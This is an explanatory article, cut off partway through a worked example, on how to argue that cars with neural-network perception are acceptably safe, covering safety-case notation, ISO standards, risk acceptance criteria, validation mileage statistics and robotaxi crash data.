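# Judging When a Safety Case for a Learned Driving Function Is Complete, and Who Decides

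## What a safety case must show when part of the car is learned

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many industries expect one before a hazardous system enters service, and car manufacturers use one to justify releasing a vehicle. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law also requires manufacturers of automated vehicles to supply a safety argument to obtain type approval. The approval authority is the public body that grants, refuses or withdraws permission to sell or operate a vehicle type.

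Driver assistance and automated driving increasingly depend on learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training a model on data. The safety case therefore has to cover a component that no engineer wrote line by line. The model is usually a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values that training sets from examples. Cars use these networks mainly for perception, which means turning camera, radar or lidar data into a description of nearby pedestrians, lanes, vehicles and signs.

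In automotive standards, "safe" means the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This is a social judgement that no measurement of the vehicle can replace. Engineers lower the risk through mitigations, which are measures that reduce the chance or consequence of a wrong output, or supply evidence about it. The risk that remains after all mitigations is the residual risk.

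The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, the level of vehicle risk below which it accepts the residual risk. One of ISO's examples is one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. The manufacturer also sets a validation target, the amount and result of testing that it accepts as showing that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO does not specify values for X or Y.

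### A claim, an argument and evidence

An argument in a safety case is a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim, with evidence supporting the lowest-level claims. Loba and colleagues work through a small example for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather, traffic and time conditions it is designed for. The ODD for these trucks includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snow.

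The overall claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves this domain, such as when heavy snow begins to fall. Three smaller claims support it: the truck determines the road type and the snowfall correctly, recognises from these values that it has left the domain, and then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. Records from tests in which trucks had to perform the manoeuvre could support the last claim.

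Goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, represents such an argument as a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England, defines the symbols.

| Symbol | Element | In the truck example |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Goal: a claim | The truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD |
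| Parallelogram | Strategy: the reasoning step | Argue from monitoring of the ODD and an enforced response |
| Circle | Solution: a reference to evidence | Test record of minimal risk manoeuvres |
| Rounded box | Context | Motorways and slip roads are inside the ODD, heavy snow is outside |

Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context. The arrows may never form a loop, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond under a claim shows that the author has not developed it yet. An oval with the letter A holds an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves without support. SCSC's example is the assumption that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. Nobody can show this for a neural network, so a reviewer should closely examine any case that assumes it.

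SCSC stresses that a tidy diagram does not make the argument true. The arrows mean that the lower claims are supposed to suffice for the upper one, and the reader has to judge whether they do. In the truck example, the template that Loba and colleagues started from contained only the first two supporting claims. A truck could satisfy both by recognising the snow and its own departure from the domain, and still drive on. A case can therefore be complete in the sense that every claim in it has evidence, and still lack a claim it needs.

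A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it, such as "The snow tests took place only in daylight." A defeater that the team cannot remove but knowingly accepts, with a reason, becomes a residual doubt. Argument confidence is how strongly the evidence justifies belief in a claim. It is unrelated to the confidence value that a network attaches to its output, such as 0.93 for "stop sign".

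When developers write the safety argument also matters. Loba and colleagues report that many in the car industry still treat it as something to complete after design and testing. The evidence that already exists then shapes the argument, a bias Loba and colleagues link to severe accidents in aviation. They prefer a scheme from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, in which the case is developed alongside the system: a preliminary version after the requirements review, an interim version after the initial design and early validation, and an operational version with full evidence before service.

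### Faults, and failures without a fault

Two standards cover different causes of hazardous behaviour. The current edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These systems may malfunction because a component breaks at random or because a developer made a systematic error in the hardware or software. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe when it works as intended.

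ISO 21448 covers dangerous vehicle behavior that occurs even though everything works as built. Such behavior results from a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the function's design. The specification may be incomplete, for example by omitting an uncommon road sign, or the technical capability may be inadequate, as when a sensor's range is too short. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies.

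ISO 26262 applies if a sign-detection network misses a sign because a memory chip has failed, while ISO 21448 applies if the network misses the sign even though the hardware is sound and the code is correct. ISO expressly assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. The boundary is debatable, since ISO concedes that one could regard a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, but it separates the two because they call for different measures. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025, and the vocabulary for a third edition of ISO 26262 was still a working draft in March 2026. ISO (2024) has also added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

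### The path of one missed stop sign

Engineers at Bosch, the German automotive supplier, connected these standards to the peculiarities of neural networks. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the connection with a car that should stop at a kind of sign its network has never seen.

The path begins during development, with training data that contains no similar signs. This gap is the safety concern, meaning a property of the network, its data or its evaluation that can cause a functional insufficiency or make safety hard to assess. Training on this data leaves the network unable to recognise the sign, which is the functional insufficiency. Every car with this network has the weakness, but it has no effect until a car approaches such a sign. That encounter is the triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that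 turns the insufficiency into a wrong output. The network reports no stop sign, so the car drives into the junction without stopping, and only this last step is hazardous behaviour.

The path can also end before a hazard arises. If the network mistakes the new sign for another one that requires a stop, the car still stops. The encompassing system, the vehicle system that contains the network, can also compensate for an error. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, describe an object tracker that bridges a single video frame in which the network overlooks a pedestrian. Several missed frames in a row are much more serious. They also consider a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead. The car needs a minute to get there, so the miss will probably do no harm, but common test metrics count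 it the same as a miss directly in front of the car.

Abrecht and colleagues also describe another way the same wrong output can occur. Someone places an adversarial patch, a pattern that misleads networks, in the scene, and the network overlooks a stop sign that it would normally recognise. The concern here is brittleness, which means that small changes to an input cause large changes in the prediction even when the input's meaning stays the same. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could help with the unknown sign, but the patch calls for training on adversarial examples or a second type of sensor. The Bosch engineers therefore sort problems by source, because a team could not tell from a list of wrong outputs what to repair.

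The patch also shows how standards can leave it unclear which one covers an analysis. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A sticker beside the road exploits a weakness in perception without tampering with the vehicle, so the manufacturer has to decide which team will handle it.

### Why a network resists the usual proof

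For conventional software, engineers write down what a function must do, programmers write code that does it, and testers check the code against the requirements. Each of these steps is difficult with a perception network.

Nobody can state the requirement in full. No rule describes every pedestrian in every posture, coat and light, and Willers and colleagues give this as the reason for using deep learning. Engineers can describe an intersection by its lanes, signs, traffic and weather, but the network receives pixels. A grey image of one million pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^1,000,000 possible forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. The ODD therefore remains a coarse description in human terms, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the properties of the world that matter. Safety engineers use the term "open context" for an environment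 that no one can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing.

Nobody writes the behaviour either. Developers choose the network's architecture, the training data and a loss function, a formula that scores each error. Training then adjusts the network to make the average loss small:

average loss = (1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ an input such as an image, yᵢ its correct label and f(xᵢ) the network's output. The procedure finds correlations between pixels and labels, and people mostly can't interpret the features it learns. Willers and colleagues conclude that this hinders common methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Two networks can also have the same average loss but completely different weaknesses.

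The formula also differs from risk as safety engineers understand it. Frequent situations dominate the average because they supply most of the examples, and the formula does not include severity. A standard loss can penalise mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can add weights for severity or include more examples of dangerous cases, but either choice builds a safety judgement into training, and the safety case has to justify it.

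The remaining evidence comes from testing, and every test set is only a sample of the situations a car may meet. Test results carry over to the road only if the training data, the test data and the situations on the road are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In practice, consecutive video frames look almost alike, so they are not independent, and developers who repeatedly tune a network against the same test set gradually fit it to that set. Traffic also changes over time. Many datasets contain no electric scooters, and a detector trained on such a dataset would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

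Willers and colleagues describe a dilemma in testing for rare dangerous situations. Waiting for them to occur by chance would take an impossible amount of driving. But if testers add them by hand, the test set no longer represents real driving, and its score is no longer a sound estimate of performance on the road. Testers also choose scenes that look difficult to a person, while the network may fail on a scene that looks ordinary.

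### From nine concerns to fourteen

Willers and colleagues divided these difficulties into nine safety concerns and paired them with ten mitigation approaches. Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first list, extended it to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the network's characteristics, and its analysis and evaluation. The table shows the lists side by side, with the group of each revised concern in brackets.

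| Concern in 2020 | Mitigation approaches in 2020 | Concern in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data do not approximate the real world well | Data acquisition strategy; reliable confidence output; testing; deep analysis of test results; labelling guidelines | Limited specifiability of the ODD (open world); insufficient coverage of the ODD (open world); susceptibility to data biases (data); domain mismatch (data) |
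| Distributional shift over time | Reliable confidence output; continuous learning and updating | Distributional shift over time (open world) |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Grey-box methods | Incomprehensibility (network) |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Data acquisition strategy; reliable confidence output; testing; deep analysis of test results; continuous learning and updating | Unknown predictions for rare cases (evaluation) |
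| Unreliable confidence information | Reliable confidence output; grey-box methods; testing | Uncertainty quantification challenges (network) |
| Brittleness | Reliable confidence output; adversarial threat models and defences; testing; deep analysis of test results; continuous learning and updating | Brittleness (network) |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Data partitioning guidelines | Leakage in the development cycle (data) |
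| Dependence on labelling quality | Labelling guidelines | Insufficient labelling quality (data) |
| Metrics that neglect safety | Evaluating performance with respect to safety | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation (evaluation) |
| None | None | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process (network) |
| None | None | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation (evaluation) |

One mitigation, a data acquisition strategy, specifies which roads, weather, objects and sensor positions the data must contain. The team then searches the raw data for aspects the strategy missed. Reliable confidence output lets the rest of the vehicle detect when a prediction is doubtful, so that it can give more weight to another sensor or hand over to the driver. Grey-box methods show which parts of an image were decisive for a prediction. A threat model describes what an attacker can do, and the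 team has to settle it before choosing a defence. Deep analysis of test results covers both errors and correct answers that the network gave with high uncertainty, since those may have been right by luck. Continuous updating takes place mainly in a data centre, where engineers train and validate a new version before it replaces the old one in the car.

The largest change in 2024 was to split the first concern into four. The old wording covered both a world that no one can specify and images from the wrong type of camera, which are problems for different people in a company. One of the two additions concerns choices made in training, such as adversarial training, which can make a network worse on ordinary images. The other concerns the gaps between what developers want, what they specify and what the trained network does. Neither has a mitigation in the table because Abrecht and colleagues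 chose only to describe problems.

There is no proof that fourteen is the right number. The list came out of discussions among safety experts, and other researchers categorize the problems differently. Sämann and colleagues count five insufficiencies and include efficiency as one of them, since a correct answer that arrives too late is as bad as a wrong one. Abrecht and colleagues classify that problem under evaluation. A manufacturer that addresses every row has worked through a well-informed checklist but still has to argue that nothing important is missing.

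Going through the table row by row does not establish how much work each row needs. Willers and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their mitigations differed greatly in maturity and complexity. A reviewer can check fairly easily whether frames from one video sequence ended up in both the training and the test data. By contrast, researchers had broken one published defence against adversarial examples after another, and the paper named only two approaches that were somewhat effective and had some acceptance in the field. For incomprehensible behaviour, the table lists only grey-box methods. According to the paper, these cannot support an analytical safety evaluation, and their trustworthiness still needs proof.

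The paper also left open when a concern is sufficiently mitigated. Deciding this requires a threshold for some measured property of the network, and in many cases no analysis yields one. One example is calibration error, which measures how far a network's confidence can be trusted. Testers sort predictions into bins by their stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over the bins, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. Both depend heavily on the number of bins, which has no single correct value, and neither indicates how large an error a car can tolerate. Willers and colleagues hoped that standardisation would provide enough experience to define suitable thresholds. The 2024 revision did not supply them, on the grounds that evaluating a mitigation usually requires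 a concrete system and task.

The fourteen concerns are also limited to perception networks that use supervised learning (including semi- and self-supervised variants), have no recurrent connections and operate without a feedback loop. The analysis assumes that the vehicle's sensors and intended use stay fixed. A network that also plans or steers falls outside this scope because its output moves the car and so changes the next image it receives. A small error can then lead it into situations that its training data never contained. Abrecht and colleagues say that end-to-end systems, in which one model turns sensor data into driving decisions, involve further learning methods and challenges. The safety case for such a system needs its own analysis in addition to the fourteen concerns.

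## Setting the level of risk the vehicle may carry

Both ISO and European law let the manufacturer choose the X in "one accident per X kilometres". *Risk Management Core* (2023) cites the EU regulation under which the manufacturer of an automated driving system defines its own acceptance criteria, and adds that nobody has specified a reasonable level of risk for such systems. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its figure by comparing the vehicle with something else, and the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

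### Five grounds for accepting a risk

ISO 21448 lists four grounds for setting acceptable risk and permits others. Under the first, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the manufacturer keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the harm it would prevent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) says that the evidence comes from studies of whether further measures are feasible. ALARP has no fixed limit, so a manufacturer can't stop improving a vehicle just because it is already safer than human drivers. But a dangerous vehicle can pass if every remaining improvement is very expensive. The outcome depends on what society will pay to prevent a death, and on cost estimates that usually come from the manufacturer.

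GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. The risk limit comes from accident statistics or the criteria for the older system. The argument for GAMAB is that people already live with the older system's risk. But GAMAB also carries forward whatever risk the public accepted in the past, including risks that people tolerated only because they had no alternative.

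Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, school-age children. Railway engineers put this rate at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and allow a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. MEM is based on the view that each individual has a claim to protection, however much everyone else gains, so the deaths a vehicle prevents do not offset the risk it adds.

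Positive risk balance means that the vehicle causes less harm overall than human drivers would. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes growing attention to this criterion and links work on a new ISO standard to the 2017 recommendations of a German ethics commission. The criterion reflects the public health principle that every death counts the same, so a gain for one group can offset a loss for another.

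The average for human drivers, though, includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, cites figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. A car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

The competent and careful driver is a stricter standard, and it applies to conduct. Testers put the vehicle in a situation and compare what it does with what such a driver would do. The standard reflects what road users expect of one another, and courts judge drivers on the same basis. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study for the British transport department, reports on a consultation by the Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain. They consulted on three standards,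 and none won a majority: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and better than the average driver. The study adds that human ability varies greatly with age, training, health and distraction, so someone still has to decide what "competent" means in numbers.

A regulator could skip the comparison and name a figure. HORIBA MIRA describes two successive EU drafts for automated shuttles. The first set an indicative target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of operation, and the second set 10⁻⁷. At an average of 25 mph, the first target allows one death per 25 billion miles and the second allows one per 250 million. The second draft also dropped the statement that the number was meant to improve on human driving. A hundredfold change between drafts suggests that the number had no firm basis.

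### One taxi fleet, several verdicts

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 driverless taxis each covers 50,000 miles a year, or 500 million miles in total. Suppose also that the manufacturer knows the fleet's true fatality rate is 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3 deaths a year. If human drivers on the same roads matched the American average for 2013, which Kalra and Paddock give as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would be involved in about 5.5 deaths a year over the same distance. The balance is therefore positive, and on that criterion the manufacturer can release the taxi.

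Now suppose a thermal camera would lower the rate to 0.4, preventing one death a year. It costs $600 per taxi and lasts five years, so equipping the fleet would cost $1.2 million a year. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the camera is clearly practicable, and the taxi fails ALARP until the manufacturer fits it.

Suppose a child steps out between parked vans 15 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 30 km/h. A competent, attentive driver would react after one second, brake at 7 m/s² and stop after 13.3 metres. The taxi's network needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the child, and the taxi covers 12.5 metres in that time. If it then brakes at the same rate, it hits the child at about 21 km/h.

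| Criterion | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, against 1.09 for human drivers | Accept |
| ALARP | $1.2 million per death prevented, against a value of $10 million | Reject until the camera is fitted |
| GAMAB | 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, against 0.5 for an older driverless fleet | Reject |
| MEM, for someone who rides 1,000 miles a year | At most 0.6 in 100,000 a year, against a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Accept |
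| MEM, for someone who rides 5,000 miles a year | Up to 3 in 100,000 a year, against the same limit | Not shown to be acceptable |
| Competent and careful driver | Hits a child whom an attentive driver would have spared | Reject |

The MEM rows assume the worst case, in which everyone killed is a lone passenger. The GAMAB result would reverse if the manufacturer chose human-driven taxis as the existing system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) treats ISO's four principles as a group that keeps risk no greater than that of a competent human driver or an existing system. The taxi example shows why a safety case shouldn't rely on that reading and has to name the criterion, the reference and the reason for choosing them. Otherwise, a manufacturer could do the calculations first and then pick a criterion and reference that its vehicle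 passes.

### From criterion to validation target

ISO shows how to turn an acceptance criterion into a validation target with the example of an emergency brake that might activate for no reason and cause a car behind to hit the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues set out the steps.

The manufacturer first chooses a benchmark. Here it is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which the brake must not exceed. If cars in a country drive 700 billion km a year and have 70,000 rear-end collisions, the rate is one collision per 10 million km. ISO suggests using the high estimate for distance and the low estimate for collisions, which makes the criterion stricter. The manufacturer can also add a safety factor.

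The next step is statistical. Assume that events happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The expected number in a distance T is λT, and the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of seeing none:

P(no events in T) = e^(−λT)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which a clean record has only a 5% chance, set the probability to 0.05:

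e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

λ ≈ 3.0/T

If the vehicle covers distance T with no events, the team can exclude a rate above 3.0/T at 95% confidence, because a vehicle with any higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that the vehicle has a 95% chance of being safe.

For the emergency brake, the criterion of one collision per 10 million km becomes a validation target of 30 million km without a single unintended braking. That is stricter than it needs to be, because most unintended brakings don't cause a collision. ISO therefore allows the manufacturer to divide the accepted rate of harm by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm:

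accepted rate of behaviour = accepted rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity))

Suppose another car is close behind in one of every five unintended brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of four such cases, and every collision is severe enough to count as harm. One unintended braking in 20 then causes harm, so the manufacturer can accept one unintended braking per 500,000 km, and the target falls from 30 million km to 1.5 million km.

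Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise this step. ISO's example treats the probabilities as known from field data, but they depend on the vehicle. An automated system that works only in traffic jams nearly always has a car close behind. If the probability of a car close behind rises from one in five to nine in ten, the target rises to about 6.7 million km. Several kinds of hazardous behaviour can also cause the same harm, and ISO's example does not add up their contributions. If unintended braking alone accounts for the whole accepted rate, none is left for harm from braking too late or swerving.

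The calculation also depends on where the car drives. A million kilometres on empty roads provide little evidence about driving with other cars close behind, so ISO 21448 requires the tests to cover the relevant situations, known and unknown. Putze and colleagues also note that the standard's binding clauses don't require numbers. A manufacturer may evaluate every risk in words, and the formulas appear only in a guidance annex.

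### How far a car must drive to prove it rarely kills

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-event rule to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They wrote it in terms of the chance of getting through each mile without a death, which gives practically the same answer:

T = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years in the best case, where nobody dies.

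If the team allows for one death, a vehicle at the limit must have only a 5% chance of producing none or one. Writing m for the expected number of deaths:

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.74, and dividing by the same death rate gives about 435 million miles. Allowing one death therefore adds 160 million miles to the test. The team has to choose between the two plans before it starts. If it aims for 275 million miles, sees a death and then extends the test to 435 million, a vehicle exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. After a failed test, the team has to start a new one, with changes to the vehicle if the event was serious enough.

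The zero-event test also fails many good vehicles. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has a 22% chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death, and even one with a tenth of the human rate fails about a quarter of the time. The bottom row of the table shows Kalra and Paddock's calculation for a fairer test, which has an 80% chance of showing that a car is safer than human drivers if it really is 20% safer.

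| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The human death rate also varies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. A higher human rate makes the test easier for machines by shortening the death-free distance. Using the paper's figure of 1.34 for 2022, that distance falls to about 224 million miles.

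Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show a vehicle is safe by test driving it before release. That still holds for a new vehicle, because driving 275 million miles with an unproven system would itself put the public at risk. Since 2016, however, driverless cars have gone into service, and some have covered such distances after entering service.

### What the driverless fleets have shown

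Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Its researchers first compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their 2025 extension of the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, which found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers in general. The reduction was still 90% when compared with drivers of the newest cars with modern assistance systems, so the advantage doesn't come only from comparing new cars with old ones.

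Waymo's *Safety Impact* data cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had on the same mix of streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

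The comparison comes from Waymo, which sells the rides, but other researchers can check much of it. Waymo must file the crash reports with the federal road safety agency, and it publishes the list it used. It raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes but did not adjust the rate for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also consider the comparison limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark leaves out freeways as well, so the results provide little evidence about freeway driving and none about another manufacturer's car.

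Deaths are harder to assess, partly because none of Waymo's four outcome categories separates them from serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about 3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the zero-event rule requires. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it covers motorcycles, trucks and every kind of road. And the rule assumes a constant rate, but the system and the cities it served changed over the years the fleet was driving.

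It is reasonable to infer that a car with so few serious injuries very probably causes fewer deaths too, but this assumes that its rare failures resemble its common ones. HORIBA MIRA warns that a low rate of minor events doesn't guarantee control of all major hazards. For example, a car could handle intersections very well and still have a rare weakness that is usually fatal when it appears.

Even serious-injury crashes can be too rare for a reliable comparison. Waymo reported none in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It can therefore include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether crashes have become rarer.

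### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a good average can hide two things. One is risk that has moved from some road users to others. Suppose human drivers' 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles consist of 0.90 people in vehicles and 0.19 pedestrians, while the invented taxi's 0.60 consist of 0.20 people in vehicles and 0.40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by almost half, but pedestrian deaths would more than double. Pedestrians would bear this added risk without benefiting from the ride or being asked to accept it.

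The other is negligent driving. Twenty years without an accident doesn't excuse a driver in court for running a red light. Koopman holds that a good record shouldn't offset an automated vehicle's negligence either, and that a taxi that hits a child an attentive driver would have avoided has been driven negligently even if the fleet saves lives overall.

ISO 21448 partly addresses the first complaint. Putze and colleagues quote its requirement that, besides meeting the acceptance criteria, the vehicle has "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A manufacturer that knew about the pedestrian figures could not rely on the average alone. But the requirement covers only known scenarios, and what counts as "unreasonable" still depends on the same judgement as before.

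Another reply is to break the average down. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so there is no sign that its fleet has shifted injuries onto these groups. The smallest significant reduction, 48%, is in rear-end collisions. These figures answer Koopman's first objection for one fleet, but not completely. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so the comparison leaves out a crash between two other cars trying to avoid a taxi that brakes oddly. The breakdown doesn't address negligence, because it counts crashes regardless of fault.

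Defenders of the average also argue that delay leads to more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars allowed on the road early might improve sooner and save more people overall, but also that a crash by an immature car could provoke a backlash strong enough to stop the industry. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) treats the choice as a trade between smaller risks now and larger gains later. The argument is strong if only the total number of lives saved matters. It doesn't answer Koopman's point about fairness, since the people hurt in the early years aren't necessarily the ones who benefit later. It also depends on the cars improving, which a manufacturer can only promise at release.

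The alternative, judging conduct, involves too many cases to test in full. HORIBA MIRA calculates that a situation with 20 variable features, each with 10 possible values, produces 10²⁰ test cases. A team can check the taxi against a competent driver in only a well-chosen sample of these. Those checks can expose a bad vehicle quickly, but passing them isn't enough to certify a vehicle as good. An average, by contrast, covers failures that nobody thought to test, provided the fleet has driven far enough.

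The two kinds of criterion detect different failures, and HORIBA MIRA would let manufacturers use them together. A cautious manufacturer could require a positive balance overall, set a separate limit for pedestrians, and treat any clearly negligent behaviour as a defect to repair regardless of the totals. The fleet would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show by driving alone that the taxi kills pedestrians no more often than the human rate of 0.19 per 100 million miles. Before release, the evidence for the pedestrian limit therefore has to come from other sources, including how well the network detects pedestrians.

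## Turning the vehicle's risk limit into a threshold for the network

An acceptance criterion limits harm per kilometre of driving, but testers in a data centre can only count what the network gets right and wrong in recorded images. The manufacturer therefore sets thresholds, which are the values that measured properties of the network must reach to count as sufficient. It must also explain why a network that reaches them will keep the vehicle within its risk limit.

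### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The main ISO guidance for this step is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in series-production vehicles, with a focus on machine learning. The vehicle's engineers still analyze hazards and risks under the older standards. They give safety requirements to the team developing the network, which refines them into requirements that testers can check.

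In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) sets out the rules for this refinement in a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. Each refined requirement must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. The team must justify the refined requirements as a reasonable way to meet the vehicle-level requirements or address the insufficiencies. Every test of the network needs a pass/fail criterion, and the team must confirm that the original requirements hold once the network runs inside the vehicle. The team must also tell the vehicle's engineers where the network falls short.

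None of these rules contains a number. ISO acknowledges that it cannot set detailed requirements for achieving "an acceptably low level of residual risk", because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Instead, it offers principles for building an argument for each project. ISO's document has about a page on metrics and threshold design, and a non-binding annex describes typical performance metrics.

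Leaving numeric thresholds out of ISO/PAS 8800 makes sense, because a car with a map of every stop sign can tolerate more missed signs than a car that relies on its camera alone. A single figure would be too strict for the first car and too lax for the second. But without one, an assessor has no outside figure to compare with the manufacturer's, and a manufacturer that follows the standard in full must still defend every threshold itself.

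ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard. ISO abandoned a plan for two new specifications of this kind, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two International Standard projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and any application, so it is unlikely to contain a threshold for a sign detector. Later parts may go into more detail on machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, also lists two technical reports that the ISO committee began in June 2026: *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

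### From missed signs to camera frames

Hawkins, a specialist in safety cases for AI at the University of York, uses the example of a network that detects stop signs in camera images for an automated vehicle. He goes through the process once to illustrate it, so his figures are not recommendations.

| Quantity | Value in the use case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | A permitted number, not stated | Vehicle safety analysis, resting on a judgement of acceptable risk |
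| Distance within which detection counts | 80 metres | Derivable from speed and braking |
| Frames with a correct detection | 95% | Judgement, with no calculation |
| Frames without a false detection | 99% | Judgement, with no calculation |
| Error in the sign's position | At most 1.2 metres | Judgement about road layouts |
| Mean average precision | At least 0.90 | Judgement about a trade-off |
| Haze level up to which the model holds 0.90 | 0.5 | Measurement |

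The first step is to decide how many stop signs the car may miss. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one collision per 10 million miles from this cause. Suppose also that only one missed sign in 10,000 ends in a collision, because the junction is usually empty or the car brakes for crossing traffic anyway. The car may then miss one sign per 1,000 miles. If it passes 500 stop signs in that distance, it may miss one sign in 500:

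permitted chance of missing a sign = 1 / 500 = 0.2%

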